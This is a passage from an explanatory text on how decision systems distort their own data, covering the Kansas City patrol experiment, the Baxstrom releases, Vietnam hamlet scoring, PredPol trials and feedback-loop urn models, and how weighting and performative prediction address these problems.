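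The act bars agencies from cutting, stopping or refusing benefits because of a match until someone has independently verified the information. Where relevant, the agency must confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the person could actually use it, and when they had it. Checking when they had it would have caught Ohio's mismatched dates. The agency must also tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it, normally 30 days if the program has no period of its own. The act makes exceptions, including one for some kinds of data that an agency's review board considers highly reliable. It covers matches that use federal records, so it may not apply when a state compares two of its own files.

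The law also required agencies to weigh costs and benefits before matching. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the act did little to improve agencies' decisions about matching or the analyses behind them. This finding concerns how agencies justified their programs, so it does not show whether verification and notice saved individual families from wrongful cuts.

Appeals correct some mistakes but are a poor way to count them. To appeal, a family has to receive the notice, understand it, suspect that the office is wrong and have time to pursue the case. Even if every family that appealed a wrongful closure won, a count of those wins would miss the families that didn't appeal. People who received too much have no reason to appeal.

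| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful closures | 200 | 50 |
| Share of those families that appeal | 5% | 40% |
| Successful appeals | 10 | 20 |

Office A makes four times as many mistakes as Office B, but Office B appears twice as bad. Office B might simply be near a legal aid center. If both offices used successful appeals to retrain a model, they would correct it most for the kinds of families who already had help.

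To estimate wrongful closures, an agency needs a random sample of closed and refused cases, including those that nobody appealed. Reviewers should contact the families and check eligibility as thoroughly as they would for an active case. Some families will have moved or will not want to talk, so the agency should also report how many it could not interview.

### Sampled error rates in food aid

The United States has since tied much larger sums to a sampled error rate. The federal government had always paid the full cost of benefits under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the successor to Food Stamps. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, as enacted, requires states with high error rates to pay a share of that cost from October 2027.

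| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Yearly cost to a state with $1 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

This score is less one-sided than the old AFDC penalty because it adds underpayments to overpayments. In fiscal year 2024, the national rate was 10.93 percent, of which underpayments made up 1.67 points. But wrongful refusals and closures do not count, so the document demand in the earlier example would still improve a state's score. States review refusals and closures separately, and the results do not affect what states pay toward benefits.

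The sharp thresholds make sampling error expensive. A state whose true rate is 5.8 percent could easily draw a sample that puts it at 6.2 percent, and in the table's example it would then owe $50 million. The law also lets states delay payment if their rate reached about 13.3 percent in fiscal year 2025 or 2026, so for a time a state at 14 percent can owe less than one at 7 percent. States may use either year's rate for their first bill, and both years are now over, so any effect of the law on refusals may already have begun. The error rate alone will not show that effect.

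### Amsterdam's trial

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer way to choose welfare applications for investigation, and tested it before adopting it. A 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* describes the model, called Smart Check. It scored applications on 15 characteristics and was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The city left out nationality and gender, but other characteristics can still be related to both.

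In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Its developers reweighted the training cases, which greatly reduced the gap. Reweighting could balance the model's mistakes on old cases, but it added no information about people the city had never investigated.

The city then ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications over about three months in 2023 and compared the results with its caseworkers' work. The model flagged more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, and was little better at identifying those who needed it. The bias also returned in a different direction, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city ended the project.

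The live trial revealed problems that the tests on old records had missed, and the city acted on them. The evidence that the model was no improvement is stronger than the evidence about the new bias, because only some of the 1,600 applicants were flagged, and dividing them by nationality or gender leaves groups so small that a few cases can change the result. Still, the reversal suggests that a correction fitted to past cases may not hold for new applicants.

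A trial like this can also miss some of the model's wrong flags. If an eligible applicant gives up because of the extra questions, the city may record a withdrawn application and never learn that the flag was wrong. The city could count those mistakes too by following up a random sample of withdrawals and refusals.

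## Varying the decision to learn its effect: experiments and accidents

Neither random audits nor a full count of errors can measure how much a decision changes the outcome. Suppose a police department sends three patrol cars to a busy district, which has 300 burglaries that year, and one to a quiet district, which has 100. If each car prevents 20 burglaries, the two extra cars prevent 40, yet the records show 200 more burglaries in the district with more cars. Every record is accurate, but the comparison misleads because the department sent the cars where it expected crime.

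Let *Y*(*c*) be the number of burglaries a district would have with *c* cars. The gap between the two districts then has two parts:

*Y*busy(3) − *Y*quiet(1) = [*Y*busy(3) − *Y*busy(1)] + [*Y*busy(1) − *Y*quiet(1)]

200 = −40 + 240

The first bracket is the effect of the extra cars, and the second is the gap that would have existed anyway. The records never contain *Y*busy(1), so nobody can separate the two from the files alone. If the department drew lots among many districts to assign the cars, the second bracket would average out to about zero. An accident can also make the effect measurable. A court ruling, a rounding rule or a new software setting may change a decision for reasons unrelated to the expected outcome. Like the old railway routes in the highway research, the accident must also affect the outcome only through that decision.

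Studies of policing in the 1970s rarely met these conditions. Chaiken (1976), in *What's Known About Deterrent Effects of Police Activities*, found a fault in nearly every study. Some confused reported crime with true crime, and others confused cause with effect, because cities tended to add police after crime rose. Most of the studies were consistent with the view that a large increase in police activity reduces crime for a while.

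### The Kansas City experiment

In 1971 a group of police officers in Kansas City, Missouri, wanted to spend more time on burglary, young offenders and residents' fear of crime. That would have left less time for routine patrol, and some of them asked whether routine patrol did any good. The department agreed to test it, and the Police Foundation, a private research organization, paid for the evaluation. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) reported the results.

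The experiment covered 15 beats with about 148,000 residents. A computer sorted the beats into five groups of three, matched on crime, calls for service, ethnic composition, income and how often residents moved. In each group, one beat kept its usual single car, and a second, "proactive" beat got two to three times the usual patrol. Cars entered the third, "reactive" beat only to answer calls, and spent their free time on its boundary or in a neighboring proactive beat.

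The experiment began on July 19, 1972, but by mid-August the division was short of officers, some officers were breaking the rules, and those assigned to reactive beats were bored. The police chief suspended the experiment, added officers and retrained them. The experiment restarted on October 1 and ran for a year.

Because police could distort their own crime and arrest records, the evaluators also surveyed victims. They interviewed 1,200 households before the experiment and about as many afterward, along with 110 businesses. They compared how each measure changed in the three kinds of beat.

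| Measure | Comparisons between kinds of beat | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that victims described | 69 | 0 |
| Crimes in police records | 51 | 1 |
| Crimes that victims said they had reported | 48 | 5 |
| Arrests | 27 | 0 |
| Residents' fear of crime | 60 | 5 |
| Response time | 42 | 1 |
| All measures, including others | 648 | 40 |

At the usual threshold, chance alone makes about one test in 20 look significant. The 40 significant results were 6 percent of the total, and they followed no consistent pattern. Kelling and colleagues concluded that changing routine patrol within the range they tested had no effect on crime, fear or response time.

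The row on reporting is relevant to Sohn and Kennedy's warning that crimes may go unreported where patrol cars are scarce. The survey found no consistent sign of this, but the possibility is still worth checking elsewhere. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, adjusting for changes in how readily people report crime "dramatically" alters the results of some studies of community policing.

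The arrest figures are weaker evidence against a feedback loop than they seem. A loop that runs through incidents police discover themselves should produce more arrests in the proactive beats, and none of the 27 comparisons showed this. But all 16 arrest categories were for offenses such as robbery, burglary, assault and theft, which police usually learn of when a victim or shopkeeper complains. None was for drugs, drunkenness or disorderly conduct, so the experiment mainly tested for the loop where it was likely to be weakest. Seven of the 16 categories also had too few arrests, or too erratic a history, to analyze.

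### How much patrol changed, and what the experiment could detect

Richard Larson, an operations researcher, argued in 1975 that the reactive beats had never lost their visible police presence, because cars kept driving in to answer calls. The evaluators themselves found that more officers turned up at incidents in the reactive beats, which fits his objection. This was the only significant difference among their 42 comparisons of response time.

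Pate, Kelling and Brown replied in *A Response to "What Happened to Patrol Operations in Kansas City?"* (1975) that police visibility in those beats had fallen markedly. Barbara Risman later applied Larson's own formula, based on the miles cars covered in an eight-hour shift, and also found a large difference between reactive and proactive beats. Larson defended the original objection in *Critiquing Critiques* (1982). Patrol probably did differ between the beats, but by less than the labels "reactive" and "proactive" suggest.

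Even the normal amount of patrol was small. Observers who rode along for 1,230 hours found that about 60 percent of the officers' time was free of calls and other commitments. The officers spent less than a quarter of this free time driving around on police business, such as looking for stolen cars or suspicious people. This was 14 percent of all their time, or about 68 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Doubling or tripling patrol would have added an hour or two of such driving per shift, spread over an average beat of about two square miles, and a burglar might easily not have noticed.

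The experiment was also too small to detect moderate effects. The household survey covered about 400 homes at each level of patrol. If extra patrol cut the number of burgled homes from 20 to 16, a simple comparison would find a significant difference only about one time in ten. The survey's lack of significant results therefore does not show that patrol had no effect.

Nearly 50 years later, Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, recovered the original police crime data. They left out the disputed reactive beats, compared the proactive beats with the usual ones, and combined crimes into broad categories to make moderate effects easier to detect. Their results were "not unequivocal" but suggested that proactive patrol modestly reduced crime. This is more persuasive than the original finding of no effect, although the researchers decided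 to drop a third of the beats decades after the experiment rather than in advance.

*Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?* (Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies and estimated that extra patrol reduced crime by 6 or 9 percent, depending on the method. Only the larger estimate was statistically significant. Property and violent crime fell, while recorded drug and disorder offenses rose, though the rise could have been due to chance. This pattern fits the earlier example in which extra patrols prevented burglaries and uncovered drug offenses.

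Sherman and Weisburd (1992), in *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?*, tried to fix the design problems of earlier studies with an experiment in Minneapolis. They aimed for three hours of patrol a day at small clusters of addresses, instead of spreading cars over whole beats, and found significant effects on calls for service and on crime and disorder.

### The Baxstrom releases

A prediction that someone is dangerous is especially hard to test when it leads to confinement. If a hospital holds a patient for ten years and the patient attacks nobody, the records look the same whether the confinement prevented an attack or the prediction was wrong.

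In February 1966 the US Supreme Court unintentionally created a test when it decided *Baxstrom v. Herold*. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a secure hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his prison sentence ended in 1961, and the court held that the procedure for keeping him there denied him equal protection of the law. The state then moved 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to ordinary mental hospitals. The ruling applied to them as a group, so officials could not pick out those who seemed safest.

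The sociologist Henry Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four and a half years. Steadman reported that only 20 percent, roughly 190 of the 967, were assaultive. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000), a lecture looking back on the research, he recalled that two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. He called their judgments a "substantial over-prediction" and added that others sometimes heatedly contested this conclusion.

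Most patients moved to another hospital, where staff still supervised them, so the 20 percent figure does not show how many would have been violent if New York had freed them. The patients were also middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, so some may have been dangerous when they arrived and become less so with age. But the state was still holding them as dangerous in 1966, and most did not prove dangerous in the hospitals that received them.

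Steadman and Cocozza looked more closely at 98 patients whom the ordinary hospitals later released into the community, 20 of whom were arrested. Arrests were poor validation data because half of the resulting convictions were for acts such as public drunkenness, disorderly conduct and vagrancy, and because some patients who attacked people went back to a hospital without being arrested. When the researchers counted violent acts regardless of arrest, they found 14 violent patients. Seven had been arrested for the violence and seven had returned to a hospital.

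The researchers then tried to predict who would be violent. They scored each patient's criminal history from 0 to 15, using juvenile record, earlier arrests, violent convictions and the seriousness of the original offense. Patients under 50 with a score of at least 5 were much more likely to become violent than the others.

| Released patients | Number | Violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 with a score of 5 or more | 36 | 11 | 25 |
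| All others | 62 | 3 | 59 |

Detaining the 36 would have prevented violence by 11 of the 14 violent patients, but it would have confined 25 people who did not become violent. The rule makes 28 mistakes, counting the three violent patients it misses. Predicting that nobody would be violent results in only 14, although few people would consider the two kinds of mistake equally serious. The researchers chose the cutoffs using the same 98 patients, so the rule would probably do worse on other patients.

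The table is also subject to selective observation, because hospital staff decided which patients to release and presumably kept those who worried them most. The court's ruling had avoided this problem for the full group.

The ruling also did not show whether the psychiatrists could tell more dangerous patients from less dangerous ones, because it affected only people they had already labeled dangerous and offered no comparison with similar patients they had judged safe. Zeiss, Fenn and colleagues later made such a comparison and found that 61 percent of patients held for an extended period as dangerous were assaultive over the next one to five years, compared with 26 percent of 31 matched patients who were not held for as long. The difference appeared only after the first year. The higher rate among patients held longer suggests that the decisions contained some information about dangerousness,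 although the longer confinement could itself have affected how the patients later behaved.

### A rounding rule in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, rounding in a computer program made some villages targets and spared other, similar ones. The United States began the Hamlet Evaluation System in 1967 to track security in thousands of rural settlements in South Vietnam. At first, American district advisers graded the hamlets themselves. In a revised version, in use by 1970, they answered questions on topics such as guerrilla activity, local government and the economy, and a computer calculated the grade.

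Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed how the computer used 169 of these questions. It combined groups of related answers into intermediate scores, then combined those into a number from 1 (least secure) to 5 (most secure). It rounded the number and printed only a letter grade. A hamlet at 3.49 therefore received a worse grade than one at 3.51, even though their answers were almost equally good.

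Military planners used the grades when choosing where to bomb. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold suffered more air strikes in the following months than hamlets just above it. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, Dell and Querubin attributed later differences between them to the bombing. This method, called regression discontinuity, doesn't need a lottery, but it does require that nobody can move particular cases across the threshold.

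They found that bombing increased the communist insurgency's military and political activity. It also weakened local government and reduced civic activity outside the communist movement. A low score could make a hamlet less secure, which would lower its next score and make further bombing more likely.

A tiny difference in scores could grow, as in this invented example. One hamlet scores 3.45, which rounds down to 3, and another scores 3.55, which rounds up to 4. Aircraft bomb the first, and its score falls by 0.3. The gap between them has grown from 0.1 to 0.4, and the first hamlet is too far below the 3.5 threshold for a slightly better report to lift it over.

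The estimate applies to hamlets near a threshold, and bombing may have had a different effect in places the insurgents already controlled completely. Many of the outcomes also came from the advisers' own answers, so some of the measured decline could reflect how advisers described a hamlet after an air strike.

Recording change could occur even without bombing, because advisers had reasons to alter their reports. Their superiors wanted to show progress, and some former advisers later described pressure to raise low ratings. The revised system made it harder to aim for a particular grade, because advisers answered specific questions and did not know exactly how the computer would combine their answers. They could still answer every question more favorably. If they did so equally on both sides of a threshold, Dell and Querubin's comparison would still work, but the national totals would be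 too optimistic.

### Field tests of predictive policing

Predictive policing programs mark small areas, often a block or two, where they forecast crime during the next shift. Three studies tested one family of these programs using changes in what officers saw. Mohler, Short and colleagues alternated between a program's map and a human analyst's map in Los Angeles (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*). Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler examined arrests from that trial (*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, 2018). Jabri used a change in settings in an unnamed American city of more than a million people (*Algorithmic Policing*, 2023).

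| Study | What varied | Outcome | Part of a loop it could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohler and colleagues | Whose map officers carried that day | Recorded burglary, car theft and theft from cars | Whether patrols changed the crime records the program used |
| Brantingham and colleagues | Whose map officers carried that day | Arrests by race and ethnicity | Whether patrols changed arrests, which the program did not use |
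| Jabri | Whether the program's areas reached officers | Recorded crime, calls about gunfire, traffic incidents and arrests | Whether patrols changed several kinds of record, some of which the program used |

In Los Angeles, the program and an analyst each marked 20 squares on a map for every shift, each square 150 meters on a side. A random draw then decided which map officers would receive for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days across three police divisions.

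The random draw also let the researchers test the program's forecasts on days when officers were not sent to its squares. In the Southwest division, 4.7 percent of target crimes fell in the program's squares on days when officers carried the analyst's map, compared with 3.9 percent on days when they carried the program's map. If patrols had been generating the crime reports that made the forecasts look right, the share should have been higher on days when officers carried the program's map. The difference is only about eight crimes, so it could be chance. The comparison is also weakened because the program repeated 97 percent of its squares from one day to the next, and one day's patrols may still have affected the next day's crime.

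A test in Kent, England, avoided this problem because officers never received the maps. In the Maidstone district, the program's squares contained 9.8 percent of target crimes and the analyst's contained 6.8 percent. These results are good evidence that the program predicted recorded crime better than the analysts did.

The evidence that it reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues reported a fall of 7.4 percent, using the equation

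*Y* = *μ* + *βX* + *ε*

where *Y* is a division's target crimes on a given day, *X* is the minutes officers spent in marked squares, *μ* is the division's average without such patrol, and *ε* is everything else. On days with the program's map, *β* was about −0.001, or one crime fewer per 1,000 minutes. But the random draw determined the map, and officers' workload helped determine the minutes. They visited the squares when they had time to spare, which they would have had more often on quiet days. Crime and patrol minutes could therefore move in opposite directions even if patrol prevented nothing.

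The randomized days allow a fairer comparison. By the study's counts, the Foothill division had 5.6 target crimes a day with either the program's map or the analyst's. North Hollywood had 8.7 with the program's map and 8.9 with the analyst's, and Southwest had 8.4 with either. Across the three divisions, crime was about 1 percent lower with the program's map, but chance alone could easily produce a 6 percent difference in either direction. The trial was too small to confirm a modest benefit over the analysts or to rule one out. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the program, and three others sat on its board.

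Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group between days when the program chose the squares to patrol and days when an analyst did. Officers made more arrests in the program's squares than in the analyst's, but no more than the higher crime there would explain. This is useful evidence about replacing an analyst with the program, but it does not show that either was fair, because both could have sent officers disproportionately to the same neighborhoods. It also provides little evidence about a feedback loop, because the program learned from crime reports, and a change in arrests would not have affected its predictions.

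Jabri came closest to measuring how patrols changed PredPol's data. Until November 20, 2019, the city's PredPol software marked areas using assaults, robberies, car thefts, thefts from cars and calls about gunfire. The department then added home and business burglaries, which changed the areas that officers saw. The software kept calculating areas by the old method in the background, but officers no longer received them. Jabri compared the areas that the old method marked before and after the change, adjusting for past crime and for places that both methods marked.

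| Records per 1,000 marked areas per shift | Average | Estimated effect of sending the area to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about gunfire | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 |

The program used calls about gunfire, so an increase in them could draw officers back to the same area. It also used most of the serious crimes, and a decrease in those would send officers elsewhere. If the program gave every record equal weight, the second effect would be larger, so the loop would damp on balance. The program did not use traffic incidents, so the extra ones could not affect later forecasts. If the department had included them, they would have pushed the loop toward amplification. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the program uses.

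The estimates are less certain than the reasoning behind them. The margin of error for the effect on serious crime runs from almost zero to a fall of nearly 6 per 1,000, and the traffic result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimated increase in gunfire calls is larger than the average level of those calls, so it is hard to take literally. The city also kept no record of where patrol cars went, so Jabri could see which areas officers were given but not whether they visited them.

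Jabri checked the result on serious crime by comparing areas just above and just below the program's cutoff, much as Dell and Querubin did. This gave a larger fall, of 5 crimes per 1,000. But the program's risk scores were secret, so Jabri estimated them with a neural network, which classified 92 percent of areas correctly, and discarded the areas it misclassified. Many of the discarded areas were probably near the cutoff, and those areas matter most for the comparison.

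Arrests for serious violence in the areas that officers received fell for white people but did not fall significantly for Black people. There was also weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. These results are compatible with the Los Angeles findings because Jabri studied the effect of giving officers an area at all, while Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing areas.

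None of the three studies followed a loop through repeated updates. The Los Angeles program re-estimated its model every day from the previous 365 days of crime reports. Those reports covered both days when officers used the program's map and days when they used the analyst's, so any distortion from one kind of day entered the forecasts for both. To see a loop build up, a department would have to keep each district on a single method for a year or more, train a separate model on each group's records, and compare the forecasts with an independent measure such as a victim survey. It would also need many more districts than the Kansas City experiment, which had five beats at each level of patrol.

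## Correcting the data and retraining the model

An agency that cannot run an experiment can still try to correct its records before it retrains a model on them. Statisticians have a good correction for selective observation, as long as they know how likely the agency was to see each event. Outcome change is harder to correct, and retraining alone may not fix it.

### An urn with two colors

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled a patrol feedback loop as an urn of colored balls. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B, and the goal is to divide patrols between them in proportion to crime. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the area of that color. If the officer discovers an incident there,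 the department adds another ball of the same color. The share of red balls is both the forecast of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

Suppose a visit is equally likely to uncover an incident in either area. If 60 percent of the balls are red, the next ball added has a 60 percent chance of being red, so on average the split does not change. Chance moves it up or down at first, but each new ball changes the split less as the urn fills, and the split eventually settles. If the urn starts with *r* red and *b* black balls, the final share of red follows a Beta(*r*, *b*) distribution. With one ball of each color at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the final share of red will probably be between 50 and 70 percent. A longer history with the same 60/40 split would tend to keep the final share closer to 60 percent, even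 though the correct share is 50 percent.

Suppose a visit uncovers an incident 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B. Whatever the current split, B gains slightly more than its share of new balls, and nothing in the model offsets this gain. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of black balls eventually reaches 100 percent, although the correct share is 52.4 percent.

"Eventually" can mean a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each color and visits are daily, the average path takes about 37 years to reach 60 percent black. Over that period, chance would typically move the split about as much as the difference in crime does.

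### The Oakland simulations

The urn was a way to explain an earlier result. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol in Oakland, California, with police records of drug crime. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives the program's formula for the expected crime rate in map square *n* at time *t*:

*λ*ₙ(*t*) = *μ*ₙ + Σ *θω* e^(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *μ*ₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier incidents in the square, at times *t*ᵢ. Each incident raises the rate by *θω*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *ω*. If *θ* is 0.3 and *ω* is 0.1 per day, one incident adds 0.03 expected crimes a day, and half of that is gone after a week. An officer who discovers an incident therefore makes the program more likely to pick the same square the next day.

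Lum and Isaac compared the forecasts with a synthetic population of likely drug users based on public health data. The program kept sending police back to the same neighborhoods, and when the incidents police discovered were added to the data, its forecasts moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use. Drug crime is close to a worst case for this kind of feedback because police find most of it by looking, unlike the burglaries and car thefts in the Los Angeles field trial.

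Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data to model two areas of Oakland with their urn. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, and the area with the second most started with 379. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, so the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to 100 percent. The same thing happened when they paired the first area with one that had only seven recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 a day, although the first area's correct share was then 61 percent.

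In these runs each ball also had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, to imitate a program that trains only on recent records. Ensign and colleagues report similar results when they kept every ball, but the busier area's share should then grow much more slowly. By a rough calculation of the average path, the busier area would have about 94 percent of the balls after 1,000 days if old ones disappear, and about 70 percent if they all stay. Dropping old records keeps the urn small, so each new discovery changes the proportions more.

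### Adding reported incidents

Reported incidents reach the department from both areas, wherever the officer goes. Let *w* be the weight on reported incidents and 1 − *w* the weight on discovered ones, and suppose both kinds occur in proportion to true crime, at rates *a* in area A and *b* in area B. A's long-run share of patrols, *x*, then solves

(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)*x*² − [(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*) + *w*(*a* + *b*)]*x* + *wa* = 0

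The table gives the solutions for the two examples.

| Weight on reported incidents | Area B's share, rates of 10% and 11% | Busier Oakland area's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |
| 100% (correct share) | 52% | 57% |

As long as discovered incidents have any weight, the area with more patrols contributes more of them than its crime justifies, so some error remains. Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reported incidents alone cannot remove the loop, but the error is only two or three percentage points when reported and discovered incidents count equally. They point out that the result probably looks this good because they assumed that residents' reports match true crime and do not depend on patrols.

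### Weighting incidents by the chance of seeing them

If officers spend 90 percent of their days in one of two areas, that area will produce about 90 percent of the discovered incidents even if both have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90 percent of the incidents found there and 10 percent of those found in the other area. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two draws differ in color.

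Analysts can instead keep every incident but divide each one by the chance that an officer was there to see it. This example covers 1,000 days, with incidents on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Days visited | 900 | 100 |
| Incidents discovered | 90 | 11 |
| Incidents left after discarding 90% in A and 10% in B | 9 | 9.9 |
| Weight per incident if none are discarded | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
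| Weighted incidents | 100 | 110 |

Both methods recover the true ratio of 10 to 11. Discarding is simple, but it wastes four-fifths of the records.

Tax researchers use the same weighting when they audit risky returns at a higher rate. It comes from survey statistics, where Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952:

estimated total = Σ *y*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the survey result for case *i*, and *π*ᵢ is that case's chance of selection. A case with a one-in-ten chance appears in about a tenth of the samples and counts ten times when it does, so it counts once on average.

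With the correction, the simulated Oakland urns settled near the right shares. Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol itself, in 300 simulated years for each pair of areas. Without it, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that share. Because the correction filters the records before they reach the program, a department could use it without seeing the program's code. The correction should filter only discovered incidents and count reported ones in full.

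### Where the weights fail

Weighting fails if officers never visit an area, because its selection probability is zero and there are no discoveries to weight. Discarding also fails once every patrol goes to A, because the rule then discards everything found there and the department learns nothing about either area.

Rare visits are nearly as bad. Suppose an officer goes to B one day in 100 and finds an incident on 11 percent of visits. In about two years out of three, the records will contain no incidents from B. In the remaining years, each recorded incident counts as 100, when the true total is about 40 a year. The department can avoid this only by sending some minimum share of patrols to every area.

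The department must also know where officers went. Suppose it plans to send 90 percent of patrols to A and 10 percent to B, but commanders move cars and the actual split is 70/30. If crime is equal in both areas and officers record an incident on 10 percent of visits, 1,000 daily visits produce 70 incidents in A and 30 in B. When the department divides these counts by the planned shares, it gets 78 and 300, so B appears to have almost four times as much crime as A. This error is larger than the one in the uncorrected counts. In the American city where Jabri studied PredPol, officials kept no record of where patrol cars went, so nobody could have calculated the right weights.

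The correction also leaves reported incidents unchanged, which assumes that policing does not affect them. Isaac cites evidence against this assumption from a 1998 study of 26 large American cities, in which Steven Levitt found that having 10 percent more officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent higher reporting rate for household thefts. If that relationship is causal and holds for larger changes, doubling the number of officers would raise reporting by about 12 percent. This effect is modest, and the Kansas City experiment found no consistent sign of any effect on reporting.

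Officers' behavior may matter more than their number. Matthew Desmond and colleagues estimated that minority neighborhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A forecast trained on those calls would also have fallen.

The correction also cannot fix reporting rates that differ between districts for other reasons. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues generated artificial crimes and removed some according to each district's reporting rate. Two forecasting methods predicted too few hot spots where residents seldom reported crime, although no feedback loop was involved.

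### Loops that start from unbiased data

A feedback loop can start without the biased historical records that critics of predictive policing often blame. The urn with equal crime rates can drift from an even start to a lopsided split. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) found something similar with PredPol's formula in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*. They scattered artificial crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was more dangerous than another. Each day the simulated police recorded a larger fraction of the crimes in squares with high forecasts. A feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had separated into heavily and lightly policed groups, although crime was still evenly spread.

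Chapman and colleagues conclude that the choice of model can create a biased loop without biased data. The formula counts each crime as a cause of more crime nearby, so it treats a chance cluster as a trend. But in further tests, when they removed the extra recording by police, the program correctly classified the random crime as background. The squares also did not separate when police presence added only a little to a high baseline of recording. The loop therefore needed both a formula that reacts to clusters and patrols that add to the records.

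Semsar and colleagues make a related objection, that removing the police records changed the data but not the model. Isolating the model's effect requires running different models under the same conditions. They did this for Baltimore, comparing PredPol with two simpler methods that map where past crimes were densest, one using a month of records and the other a year. They simulated 300 days in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

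Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighborhoods in five. That gap grew fastest under the one-month method in five settings. Both measures of inequality between individual neighborhoods changed most slowly under the one-year method in six settings. This fits the calculation for Oakland, in which dropping old records speeds up the loop. Semsar and colleagues conclude overall that PredPol amplified bias faster than the simpler methods and might do worse over a longer period, but the ranking of the methods depends on the measure.

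In some settings the bias was toward sending more officers to White neighborhoods, the opposite of what critics usually expect. But the simulation treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so it could not reveal any bias already in them.

### When retraining settles down

The urn assumes that a patrol reveals crime without changing it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory for models whose use changes the data, including the outcomes themselves. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results when an agency uses that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data its own use produces:

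PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *ℓ* is the loss, a measure of error such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model, the kind Farina and Perdomo study, only needs to have the lowest loss on the data its own use produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

A simplified version of an example from the paper shows the difference. Suppose a lender charges a group of borrowers more when it forecasts more defaults, and their default rate is 0.6 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the forecast. A forecast of 70 percent leads to a default rate of 74 percent. The lender retrains its model and forecasts 74 percent, which leads to a rate of 74.8 percent, and the forecasts soon settle at 75 percent. That forecast is stable and exactly matches the default rate, with an average squared error of 0.1875.

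The optimal forecast is 83.3 percent. It leads to a default rate of 76.7 percent, so it is almost seven percentage points too high, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because pushing more borrowers into default makes the outcome easier to predict. A loss that measures only accuracy gives no weight to the extra defaults, so an agency that cares about them has to include them in the loss.

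Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The number *ε* limits how much the data can change when the model changes, and *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. *γ* measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For the lender this factor is 0.2, so each retraining removes at least four-fifths of the distance. When the model's influence is small, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

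If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of congestion is 50 percent or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. A forecast of congestion leaves the road empty, so the retrained model forecasts a clear road, drivers crowd back onto it, and the forecasts alternate forever. Farina and Perdomo note that jumps like this are common in practice because officials often act only when a score crosses a threshold, and that a stable model may then not exist.

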